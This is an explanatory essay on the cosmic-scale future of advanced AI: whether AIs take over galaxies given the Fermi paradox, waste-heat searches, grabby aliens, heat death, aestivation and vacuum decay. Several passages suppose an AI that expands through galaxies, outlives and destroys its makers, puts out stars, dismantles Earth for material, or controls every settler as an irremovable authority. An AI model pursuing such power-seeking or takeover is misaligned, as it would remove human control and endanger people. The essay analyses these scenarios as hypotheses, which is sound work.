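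Such a singleton would be very hard to correct if its rules were bad. Bostrom notes that when one country fails, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its people a better example to follow. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this. He suggests that a good one might maintain a variety of societies as a precaution. Variety would be even more useful between groups of galaxies that can never help each other, because the same mistake would be less likely to ruin them all. One way to allow variety is to write fewer rules. Rules that only forbade colonies to attack each other would produce far fewer difficult cases than rules for how everyone should live, but the founder would have to leave most of what happened in those galaxies to the settlers.

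## What does the absence of visible alien civilisations tell us?

If AIs usually take over galaxies once built, it should have happened already. Many Sun-like stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so other civilisations had plenty of time to build AIs before people did. Yet astronomers have found no sign of such civilisations or their AIs. Universe Today traces this puzzle, now usually called the Fermi paradox, to a lunch at Los Alamos in the 1950s, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his companions where everybody was.

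Michael Hart argued in 1975 that if civilisations able to travel between stars were common, some would have reached Earth. In 1980 Frank Tipler extended the argument to self-replicating probes, which could explore the galaxy using far fewer resources. A probe moving at 1% of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Since no probes seem to be here, Tipler concluded that there are probably no other intelligent beings.

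Applied to AI, the argument has two premises:

1. Created intelligences reliably take over the galaxies they can reach.
2. Many of them arose early enough, and near enough, for the results to be here or in view by now.

If both premises were true, people would see engineered galaxies, or an AI would have used up the Solar System and people would not exist. So at least one premise must be false. Olson points out that the makers' wishes may not matter much. A species of monks who had given up worldly gain could still build an AI carelessly, and the AI could expand without them.

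The lack of visible alien activity in distant galaxies is better evidence about whether AIs spread through the universe than Earth's survival is. If an AI had dismantled the young Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so anyone who asks why we see no aliens must live somewhere that no AI has taken. But an AI could fill a distant galaxy without affecting Earth, and we might then see it through telescopes.

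Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that no prudent species would build self-replicating probes, because the copying could get out of control and spread through the galaxy like an infection. This explains the silence only if practically every civilisation holds back. Suppose 1,000 civilisations arose in the galaxy and each had a 99% chance of never releasing such probes. About ten would release them, and the chance that none did would be 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). For an even chance that none did, each civilisation would need a 99.93% chance of never releasing them. A physical obstacle, by contrast, would stop them all.

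The prudent majority could try to stop the rest, but they would need machines throughout the galaxy to do it, so they would have to expand too.

### Searches for waste heat

Whatever an AI does with starlight, nearly all the energy ends up as heat, which has to radiate into space. A swarm of collectors at about room temperature would glow in the mid-infrared, so a galaxy full of swarms would look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Dusty galaxies can look much the same, because dust also absorbs starlight and gives off heat.

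In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues used NASA's WISE infrared telescope to check about 100,000 galaxies. They found none that was turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat, and only a few that could have been turning more than half. In 2016, Lacki looked for galaxies hidden entirely behind a screen barely warmer than empty space and found none among roughly three million. He concluded that civilisations running whole galaxies effectively don't exist in the observable universe. That conclusion goes too far, because his search covered only complete concealment at very low temperatures.

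Two searches published in 2026 are much more sensitive. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, treated all of a galaxy's mid-infrared light as possible waste heat. For a typical galaxy, this limits the waste heat to at most 1.7% to 2.9% of the total starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way, depending on the temperature of the swarms. They then estimated how common engineered galaxies could be. If a share f of galaxies were engineered, the chance of finding none in a random sample of N would be (1 − f)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/N. With 19,617 galaxies, that share is about 1 in 6,500.

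That limit is less secure than it looks. Huang and colleagues started with about 22,400 galaxies and removed those whose colours suggested a burst of star formation or a feeding black hole. They acknowledge that a heavily engineered galaxy would have similar colours, so their filter would have removed it too. They report that the limit barely changes without the filter, but they calculate it only from galaxies whose infrared light is already below the threshold, which excludes any galaxy whose machines made it brighter than that.

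Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, studied only 129 galaxies but modelled each one in detail. They used each galaxy's brightness in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, to work out how much of the heat its stars, dust and black hole could explain. To test the method, they added simulated swarms of eleven strengths, including zero, to the data for every galaxy. In quiet galaxies, which form few new stars, they could detect a swarm that caught 4% to 5% of the starlight. They could explain the light from all the real galaxies without a swarm.

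| Search | Galaxies | Engineering it could rule out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues (2015) | About 100,000 | More than 85% of starlight turned into heat | None found |
| Lacki (2016) | About 3 million | The whole galaxy behind a very cold screen | None found |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 | At least 21% of a Milky Way's starlight, at 300 kelvin | At most 1 galaxy in 6,200 |
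| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | 25% of starlight, above about 100 kelvin | Fewer than 2.6% of galaxies |

An AI that used a thousandth of its galaxy's light would go undetected in all these searches. It might even occupy most of the stars and still be hard to notice, if it kept to the dim ones. Lacki showed in 2019 that a few bright stars produce most of a galaxy's light, while dim stars are far more numerous and last much longer, which makes them a better long-term energy supply. The searches could also miss an AI that was saving its fuel for a colder universe.

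The observations also show galaxies as they were in the past. A typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' sample is about 280 million light-years away, so an AI could have taken it over within the last 280 million years without anyone on Earth being able to tell.

Other astronomers have looked for swarms around single stars in the Milky Way, which they call Dyson spheres. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars and found seven small, dim ones with more infrared light than they could explain. Several researchers then suggested that the extra light comes from very dusty galaxies that happen to lie behind the stars. According to the third *Project Hephaistos* paper (2026), nobody has measured precisely how often stars this dim have extra infrared light for natural reasons, so it is hard to say how unusual the seven are. For the fourth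 paper (2026), astronomers observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope. Curtis and colleagues reviewed this research in August 2026 and concluded that such structures are rare.

The limits on galaxies also depend on each galaxy being a separate test, which is reasonable if AIs stay in the galaxies where they began. But an AI that could cross between galaxies would take over neighbouring ones too, so observing 20,000 nearby galaxies might give us little more evidence than observing one.

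### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which other civilisations have taken much of the universe and nobody on Earth can see it. These "grabby" civilisations expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, prevent newcomers like us from arising there, and stop only when they meet each other. The model would apply equally well to AIs that had outlived their makers.

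The model by Hanson and colleagues is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. Stars much smaller than the Sun can shine for trillions of years, so if their planets are habitable, most of the time available for life is still to come. Humans look even earlier if evolution had to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet lasts. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ, so with six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. On most of the assumptions that Hanson and colleagues tried, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today.

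Once grabby civilisations had filled the universe, there would be no empty space left for new civilisations to arise in, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen early.

The model has three parameters:

- **The number of hard steps.** If Earth's life passed e hard steps in a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, the steps and the time left over should each last about 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which gives 3.9 steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value for the power in their model, with a range of 3 to 12.
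- **How often grabby civilisations appear.** Humans might become grabby within ten million years or so, which is soon on this timescale. Hanson and colleagues therefore treat today as a typical date for a grabby civilisation to start, and choose the rate that makes it typical.
- **How fast they expand.** They estimate this from the fact that nobody has seen one.

The estimate of speed works because a fast civilisation arrives soon after its light does. If one started a billion light-years away and expanded at half the speed of light, people on Earth would have a billion years to see it coming, ignoring the expansion of space. At 99% of light speed, they would have only 10 million. Slowly expanding civilisations should therefore be visible, and they would look much larger than the full Moon. Since we see none, expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light are hard to reconcile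 with observation.

With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. About one arises per million galaxies, and each eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model is less well supported than its specific numbers make it seem. The sky would look empty if grabby civilisations expanded very fast, but also if there were none, so the evidence for them is that humans appeared early. Whether they did depends on whether planets around small stars are habitable. If no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years, humans could be among the earliest 10%, which would need little explanation. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection requires ruling out small stars almost entirely, and that life on an ocean world, for example, might survive the flares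 and tidal effects usually cited against them.

The hard steps are also in doubt. In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues argued that there may have been no hard steps, and that complex life appeared roughly when Earth's environment, especially its oxygen, first allowed it. If they are right, the main reason to believe in grabby aliens disappears. Civilisations should also be more common, which makes it harder to explain why we see none.

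### Perhaps nobody else is there

A simpler explanation is that no other civilisation has arisen near us. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this seems unlikely only because people use a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the share of habitable planets where life begins.

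"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a made-up example to show the mistake of relying on averages. Suppose the chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means about 100 civilisations, and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if someone picks each factor at random from its range and repeats this many times, 21% of the galaxies are empty. This happens because a few low factors are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare, a possibility that is missed by using only the averages.

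The real uncertainty is much larger, because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate vary over many tens of orders of magnitude. Their model gives an average of 27 million civilisations per galaxy, but also a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These odds don't take into account that we have seen no aliens. If settlers from elsewhere in the Milky Way would have reached us by now, their absence raises the chances to 99.6% for the Milky Way and 85% for the observable universe.

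On this view, the likely bottleneck is the origin of life, which Earth has already passed. We can then infer very little from the lack of visible alien civilisations about whether humanity will die out or interstellar travel is possible.

That conclusion partly reflects Sandberg and colleagues' assumptions. They allowed the share of civilisations that become detectable to vary only from 1% to 100%, but allowed an enormous range for the likelihood of life arising. The model was therefore almost bound to attribute the absence of visible civilisations to the rarity of life. They accept that the result could change if the share of detectable civilisations were radically uncertain, and anyone unsure whether AIs expand at all may think it is. Still, their explanation doesn't depend on how every alien civilisation behaves, as the claim that all AIs stay at home does.

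The grabby model is closer to this than it first appears. If only one grabby civilisation arises per million galaxies, we are probably alone in the Milky Way. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. Anyone who hopes to find neighbours there should therefore put humanity's own chance of spreading below 1 in 10,000.

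### Quiet, short-lived or content

Other explanations allow for plenty of civilisations but deny that they take over galaxies in a way that anyone would notice.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) responds to the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who thinks that rational AIs would see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about the motives but thinks that AIs would still send probes, as backups against disaster at home and for scientific observation. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of collectors near Earth in nine hours. Each probe might make two or three more from local material and then stop. Within a few million years there could be a million to a billion probes, and no galaxy would look any different.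 This also answers Sagan and Newman, since a careful civilisation could limit the copying and keep the ability to shut its probes down.

But quiet expansion does not by itself explain why nobody has come here. Ivliev thinks that once the technology exists, expansion is so useful that at least one civilisation would choose it, so probes should have arrived by now. He infers that no old, stable civilisation with such technology arose close enough to reach us. The difficult step is probably earlier, between an industrial planet and AI-run industry in space.

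His inference is weak because nobody has searched the Solar System well enough. No telescope could pick out a dormant 10-kilogram probe in the asteroid belt. He also applies his argument about exceptions to whether civilisations expand, but not to how loudly they do it. If some civilisation will always choose to expand, some civilisation will probably choose to expand loudly. A single loud one could change thousands of galaxies, so quietness could explain an empty sky only if almost every civilisation were quiet.

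The astronomer Michael Garrett suggested in 2024 that AI ends most civilisations before they can live securely on more than one planet, perhaps within 200 years of becoming technological. To explain why we see no alien civilisations, this would have to happen nearly every time. Garrett recommends regulating AI and settling other planets quickly, but if those measures can work, some civilisations should have taken them and survived.

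AI is also an odd explanation for why we see no alien civilisations. A nuclear war could leave a dead planet, but an AI capable of destroying its makers might outlast them, with the same reasons to gather resources as any other AI. Garrett's explanation requires the AI to stop working too, or never to leave its planet. It works best if civilisations destroy themselves with fairly weak AI, for example by letting it run their weapons, before anyone builds a machine that could survive alone.

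Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed in 2022 that civilisations grow faster and faster, as cities do, and need major innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid running out of energy. Eventually the innovations can't come quickly enough. A civilisation then either collapses or sees the danger and gives up growth for stability, and either way it is hard to detect from far away.

Some civilisations may well do this, but it would explain the absence of visible civilisations only if all of them did it before launching a single self-replicating probe. If launches take as few resources as Armstrong and Sandberg think, a civilisation could send probes during its last years of growth and then settle down, and the probes would keep spreading without it. A stable society might also want backups, for Ivliev's reasons. The same objection applies to Vallstrom's idea that AIs stay at home because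 extra stars are worth little to them.

Geoffrey Landis's "percolation" model is unusual in allowing for exceptions. He assumed that settlers can travel only a limited distance and that some colonies never start new ones. If too few colonies start new ones, the expansion leaves large gaps, and Earth might be in one of them. This is plausible for settlers who move from star to star, but much less so for an AI that sends probes directly to every galaxy from one place, because a colony that stopped expanding wouldn't leave a gap beyond it.

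### What this means for an AI from Earth

The more likely someone thought it was that other AIs had the chance to expand visibly, the more the absence of visible alien civilisations should lower their estimate that AIs expand. If they initially gave a 50% chance that AIs reliably take over galaxies, and q is the chance that other AIs arose where their expansion would be visible, Bayes' rule reduces the 50% to (1 − q)/(2 − q). This assumes that q doesn't depend on whether AIs expand, and that people would certainly have noticed any such expansion.

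| Chance that others had the opportunity | Chance that AIs take over galaxies, given the silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 99% | 1% |

Someone who was nearly certain that the galaxy is full of older civilisations should conclude that AIs almost never expand visibly, perhaps because something makes it impossible. But Sandberg and colleagues' argument makes that certainty hard to justify. For someone who gives even odds that the galaxy is full of older civilisations, seeing no sign of them is a moderate reason to doubt that an AI from Earth would take over galaxies, and a weaker reason if people might have missed the signs.

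If an AI from Earth did expand, it might have competition. In the grabby model, a civilisation's largest share is 30 million galaxies, less than a thousandth of the number that light leaving Earth could reach. Olson also considered a case in which people see two civilisations just starting to expand, each 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky. If all three civilisations could travel faster than about 76% of the speed of light, the other two would eventually block Earth's expansion in every direction.

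Other civilisations would also change what is at stake if humanity died out. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill guesses that if all life on Earth ended, or if intelligence never evolved here again, aliens would have about a 50% chance of eventually settling our part of the cosmos. He also thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably rebuild civilisation. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that the region stayed empty. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who settles the region, and much less whether anyone does.

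The 50% is a guess that falls between the two main models. If grabby aliens exist, they would almost certainly arrive within a few billion years. If Sandberg and colleagues' higher figures are right, probably nobody is close enough to come, although someone might still evolve later.

Competition would increase the loss from delay, but the loss would still be small. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, a grabby civilisation's final territory would be a sphere with a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years. If rivals surround Earth and everyone travels at half the speed of light, starting a year later would move the border inwards by a quarter of a light-year and reduce the territory by between one part in 300 million and one part in 2 billion. That is up to about 16 times Ord's figure for a universe without rivals, but a century spent making the AI safer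 would still reduce the territory by less than a millionth.

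## Could an AI stop the universe from running down?

An AI could make the usable energy within its reach last far longer, but not forever if dark energy stays constant. Energy does useful work only when it flows from somewhere hotter to somewhere colder, as starlight flows into cold space. Each flow evens out the temperature difference that drove it, until no differences are left and the universe reaches heat death. As far as physicists know, nothing can reverse this process overall, but an AI could choose how quickly to use up the temperature differences it controlled.

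### The timetable of decay

*A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin, 1996) predicts what will happen to stars, galaxies and matter if nobody interferes. It assumes that the laws of physics never change and that people already know the relevant ones.

| Event | Years from now | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The last ordinary stars burn out | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | High |
| Galaxies lose most of their stars | About 10¹⁹ | Fairly high |
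| Protons decay, if they ever do | Probably more than 10³⁴ | Low |
| Black holes evaporate | 10⁶⁷ to 10¹⁰⁰ | Fairly high, but nobody has observed it |

Star formation will fade first, because galaxies will run out of gas in one to ten trillion years. The stars that already exist can last longer. A star's lifetime is roughly ten billion years divided by the third or fourth power of its mass in Suns, so a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass shines for about ten trillion years. Around 80% of the stars that ever formed have barely begun to age. Even after they die, two brown dwarfs, objects slightly too small to be stars, will occasionally collide and form a new star.

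Near misses between dead stars will then throw most of them out of their galaxies, and the rest will fall into central black holes.

The fate of matter is much less certain. Many theories predict that protons decay, but no experiment has detected it. The lower limit on a proton's lifetime is about 10³⁴ years for the decays theorists most expect, but only about 10²⁹ years for decays into particles that detectors miss. Adams and Laughlin assume that protons decay.

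If protons are stable, cold matter could last far longer. Dyson calculated that atoms in a frozen rock would occasionally slip past each other, so that in 10⁶⁵ years every rock would flow into a ball like a drop of liquid. In about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years, all matter would turn into iron. But *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (2024) argues that dead stars would evaporate long before that, because their gravity creates pairs of particles in the space around them, some of which escape. On this view, a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun, would last about 10⁷⁸ years. Other physicists dispute this extension of Stephen Hawking's theory of black-hole evaporation to objects that are not black holes.

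### Dyson's plan for thinking forever

Dyson asked whether life could survive all this on a finite store of energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than what it is made of, so it could move into a material suited to the cold. He also assumed that a mind copied into a colder body would have the same experiences, only more slowly.

The energy needed for each thought falls in proportion to temperature. A person has a body temperature of about 300 kelvin (300 degrees above absolute zero) and gives off about 200 watts, so a moment of consciousness, which lasts about a second, takes about 200 joules. A copy of that person running at 3 kelvin would think 100 times more slowly and use one ten-thousandth of the power, so each moment would last 100 seconds but take only 2 joules.

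Slowing down is not enough, because the copy must also get rid of its waste heat. When the temperature halves, the copy produces a quarter as much heat, but the most it can radiate falls to an eighth, so below a certain temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the copy to hibernate for a growing share of the time while its radiators kept working.

Suppose a civilisation divides its future into periods, and in each one it halves its temperature and uses half of its remaining energy. It never runs out of energy, so the number of periods has no limit. The energy it uses and the energy each thought takes both halve from one period to the next, so every period contains the same number of thoughts. Each period must last four times as long as the one before, because the civilisation thinks at half the speed and is awake for half as much of the time.

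More generally, if the temperature falls in proportion to 1/tᵖ, where t is time, the plan works for any p above ⅓ and up to ½. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity was in his day could survive forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

### Why constant dark energy rules it out

The plan works only if the universe keeps getting colder, as it would in the universe Dyson had in mind. But if dark energy is constant, the cosmological event horizon gives off faint radiation, much as Hawking predicted for black holes, and the temperature of this radiation never falls below about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A refrigerator could make something colder, but running it would take more energy than the lower temperature would save.

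Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy can power only a finite number of thoughts. Starting from today's 3 kelvin, a civilisation could halve its temperature about 100 times before it reached the minimum temperature. Its remaining energy would then power only about as many thoughts as it had in one of the earlier periods.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, made this objection soon after astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating. They went on to argue that life can't last forever in any expanding universe:

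- A civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, even if the universe contains an infinite amount, because matter and radiation thin out faster than machines can gather them.
- Hibernation needs an alarm clock. Every clock eventually breaks, and nobody would be awake to repair it.
- A finite object has a lowest energy state. A computer that gives off heat each time it clears its memory must eventually reach that state and stop.

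Even so, they calculate that beings with metabolisms like ours could have enough energy for more than 10⁵⁰ years, and they put the ultimate limits on civilisation beyond 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years.

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) replied that the argument about the lowest energy state applies only to digital minds. A digital computer stores information in states separated by fixed energy gaps, which it can no longer cross once it gets too cold. Dyson instead imagined a living cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud could expand as it cooled, giving each grain more and more possible states with no fixed energy gap between them. This may answer the third objection, but it doesn't remove the minimum temperature. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as saying that his plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

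The best remaining loophole is that dark energy may be weakening, as some recent measurements suggest. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, showed that if w (dark energy's pressure divided by its energy density) stays fixed anywhere between −1 and −⅓, the horizon's temperature falls in proportion to 1/t. That is faster than Dyson's plan requires, so the plan could work again even with accelerating expansion. The horizon would also keep growing, and they suggest, in what they call a speculative part of the argument, that this would make new, lower energy states available forever.

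Even then, an accelerating universe would leave the civilisation with finite matter and therefore finite memory, so it could think forever only by forgetting things. Freese and Kinney conclude that life might continue forever, although every individual would die. They also don't solve the alarm clock problem. An AI might keep several clocks and wake up now and then to repair them, but its sleeps would get longer without limit, so the clocks would have to become more reliable without limit too.

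Both pairs of physicists also mention making a new universe in a laboratory and moving information into it. Nobody knows whether this is possible, and it would not preserve the original universe.

### Would it pay to wait?

If the number of thoughts is finite, an AI might still want to have as many as possible. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T gives off at least

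E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, which means keeping enough information to retrace every step. But it still has to correct errors, and sooner or later it must clear the record of those errors to make room for more.

| Temperature | Minimum energy to erase a bit | Bits erased per joule |
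|---|---|---|
| 300 K (a warm room) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 K (space today) | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.5 × 10²² |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K (the horizon) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

The last row is about 10³⁰ times better than the one above it. From this, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) concluded in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation which wants to compute as much as possible should gather its resources and then sleep until space is cold. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The wait would be a little over a trillion years. Earth's mass, converted to energy and used then, would power more computation than the observable universe would if it were converted today. They suggested that astronomers may see no aliens because the aliens are all asleep.

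No AI is likely to get near the maximum gain of 10³⁰. Close to the horizon temperature, heat escapes so slowly that a civilisation the size of a supercluster would have to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues think 10⁻⁸ kelvin is more realistic. That would give a gain of 300 million over today, but using up a supercluster's ordinary matter at the necessary rate would take 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years. If protons decay after 10³³ years, the civilisation would have to use its matter faster and therefore run hotter, at about 8 millionths of a kelvin. This would reduce the gain to about 400,000.

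Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a more basic mistake in the argument for waiting, which assumes that a computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation that fills space. Today's universe has many other places to put it. An AI could run an engine between a hot object and a cold one, use the work to clear its memory, and push the disorder into the cold object. Each bit of order used up this way erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space, so the AI would lose nothing by doing this now.

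Waiting would help only after the AI had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference within it. The only difference left would then be in temperature, between that lukewarm matter and the cooling sky, and the AI should let the sky get as cold as possible before using that difference. So the two papers disagree about when to wait, and Bennett and colleagues seem clearly right that the AI shouldn't wait yet.

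The reply by Bennett and colleagues gives an AI another reason to expand. A star shining into space uses up order that nobody can get back. An AI that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore try to stop natural processes throughout its territory, putting out the stars to save the universe's resources. It would want even cold, inert matter, which it could use to build insulated boxes. Bennett and colleagues remark that such a civilisation might keep a few stars as a public art project.

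### Saving stars and gathering galaxies

An AI that valued starlight for its own sake could make it last longer by turning large stars into small ones, which live much longer. It could remove gas from a star like the Sun and build ten stars, each with a tenth of the mass. Together they would shine about a thousandth as brightly as the original for about a thousand times as long. They would also burn nearly all their hydrogen, because gas in a small star circulates all the way through, whereas the Sun will burn only the hydrogen near its centre before it swells into a giant. Lifting that much gas against the Sun's gravity would take the Sun's entire energy output for tens of millions of years, which is less than 1% of the time it has left.

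An AI that only wanted energy might let the stars burn out, because a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its whole life. If the AI could convert the remaining matter completely into energy, for example by dropping it towards black holes and collecting the radiation, it would still have more than 99.9% of the energy. Sandberg and colleagues think it would lose more to black holes that form when heavy stars collapse, which take about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars. An AI could prevent some of those collapses by adding dust to gas clouds, which would make the clouds break up into smaller stars.

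The expansion of space will cause a much greater loss, since it will carry away every galaxy that gravity doesn't bind to ours. The physicist Dan Hooper suggested a response in *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018). A civilisation would spread out quickly, build swarms of collectors around stars, and use each star's light to push the star back towards the centre. This would work best for stars with 0.2 to 1 times the Sun's mass, because heavier stars burn out on the way and lighter ones are too dim to move themselves fast enough. Hooper estimated that the civilisation could bring in stars from more than a hundred million light-years away and end up with several thousand times as much energy.

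In *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018), the astronomer Avi Loeb pointed out that it would be easier for a civilisation to move to a large cluster of galaxies, where gravity has already gathered the matter together. The largest clusters contain about a thousand times as much matter as the Milky Way and will hold together as space expands. The nearest large cluster, in the constellation Virgo, is roughly 50 million light-years away.

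Sandberg and colleagues calculated the most matter an AI could collect. To bring matter home, the AI would have to move it faster than the expansion carries it away, burning part of it as fuel to reach that speed. Even with a perfect rocket whose exhaust is pure light, only 58% of the mass would be left after accelerating to half the speed of light. The AI would also have to travel out to the matter first, while it receded further. Under these conditions, the AI could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its home supercluster, but only 7.7% of all the mass it could reach. That amount would fall by another factor of about 100 if the AI couldn't use dark matter and thin gas as fuel.

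These plans would preserve usable energy by destroying most of the universe's present structure. Moving a galaxy to avoid a collision has a similar problem. Dark matter makes up more than 95% of a typical galaxy's mass. If only ordinary matter can serve as fuel, the manoeuvre would use up practically all of it, including the stars, and leave little but the galaxy's dark halo.

Stopping the expansion by altering dark energy looks hopeless. Any change an AI made would start in one place and spread no faster than light, so it could never reach the most distant galaxies. Dark energy makes up more than two-thirds of the energy in the universe, and Sandberg and colleagues warn that releasing even a little of it might be as destructive as vacuum decay.

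### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the drop of empty space to a lower-energy state. Its best-studied form involves the Higgs field, which gives electrons and other basic particles their mass. The field has settled at a value where any small change would raise its energy, like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. But the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that the field would have even less energy at a much higher value.

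Quantum mechanics allows a tiny region of space to jump from its current vacuum state to one with lower energy, forming a bubble. If the bubble is too small, the energy of its wall makes it collapse. If it is large enough, the energy released inside outweighs the energy of the wall, and the bubble grows. Particles inside would have very different masses, and atoms could not exist. Nobody would see the bubble coming, because it would arrive almost at the same time as the light from it.

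Vacuum decay is extremely unlikely to happen naturally while there are still stars. In 2018 the physicists Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz estimated that the present vacuum will last about 10¹³⁹ years, and were 95% confident that it will last more than 10⁵⁸ years. Even at the lower figure, the chance of decay in the next 10¹⁴ years is about 1 in 10⁴⁴. The exponents depend heavily on the mass of the top quark, and current measurements don't rule out that the vacuum is completely stable. The calculation also assumes that no undiscovered particles affect the Higgs field. Such particles could make the vacuum more or less stable.

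Existing particle accelerators won't cause vacuum decay, because more energetic collisions already happen in nature without causing it. The most energetic cosmic rays hit atoms in the air with about 50 times the effective collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. But an advanced AI might be able to cause vacuum decay on purpose by building something with no natural counterpart, such as a device that pushes the Higgs field to a high value throughout a small volume. No one has shown how to do that, or that it is impossible.

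### Does settling space make disaster certain?

Some participants in online discussions of the long-term future argue that interstellar settlement would probably doom that future. They reason that there may be some act, such as triggering vacuum decay, that would destroy everything within reach, and that a single settled star system might have the resources to do it. With enough independent systems and enough time, somebody would do it, through malice, recklessness or accident.

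Suppose settlers live around 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. For an even chance that none of them triggers a disaster in a billion years, the risk at each star would have to be below one in 140 trillion per million years.

However, adding more stars cannot raise the total risk above the probability that such an act is possible at all. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that settlers could trigger vacuum decay, they should put the risk from it at about 10% even for a galaxy full of reckless settlers, because in the other 90% of cases every attempt would fail. Justifying "probably doomed" therefore requires a good reason to think that some universe-destroying act is likely to be possible, and nobody has one. Proponents reply that vacuum decay is only one candidate and that future physics may reveal others.

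Staying in the Solar System would also give less protection than the argument suggests. If a civilisation around one star can destroy everything, so can the people or AIs already here. Settling other stars would multiply the places where this might happen, but a ban on settlement would not remove the risk from the Solar System, the first and most crowded of those places.

The expansion of space would also gradually limit the damage a bubble could do. A bubble that started near Earth today could eventually reach the whole affectable universe. One that started there 50 billion years from now could reach only places that are now within about 900 million light-years, roughly one part in 6,000 of that volume. After about 150 billion years, a bubble could never leave the group of galaxies where it began. Colonies that had spread to different groups by then would be safe from each other, but the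 inhabitants of each group would still have to avoid starting a bubble of their own for trillions of years. In the very long run, settling distant galaxies is therefore the only way to ensure that a single mistake can't destroy everything.

Until then, if one settler anywhere could destroy everything, an AI that wanted to be certain of preserving the universe would have to control every settler everywhere. Proponents suggest several ways to do this. Probes could bring resources back to the Solar System instead of founding colonies, although hauling matter home would use up most of it. Probes could also build worlds of digital minds to a fixed blueprint, so that no independent civilisation could run physics experiments. Or every colony could start with the same system of government, designed before launch to make disasters impossible.

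Others in the same discussions worry that a government strong enough to do this could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. If the controlling AI misunderstood physics, its experiments could destroy everything, and no independent group could stop them. The AI also could not inspect distant colonies, so it would have to rely on rules built into them at the start.

The rules could be narrow if vacuum decay is hard to trigger. If it took a machine the size of a planet, a local enforcer would only have to watch for such machines and could otherwise leave the settlers alone. If a small laboratory were enough, the enforcer would have to watch everyone all the time. Nobody yet knows the physics that would settle this, which is a reason to find out before sending settlers who can't be called back.

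Even an AI that controlled everyone from Earth could not guarantee that the universe would be preserved. A bubble started by an alien civilisation would be just as deadly, and the AI could not police any other civilisations spreading through the same region of space until it met them.

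## Would an AI spare or protect what is already there?

An AI that wanted to make the universe's energy last could still take Earth apart for material. Preserving Earth, its people and other life is a separate aim. An AI might adopt that aim because it cared about them, or because it would lose more than it gained by destroying them.

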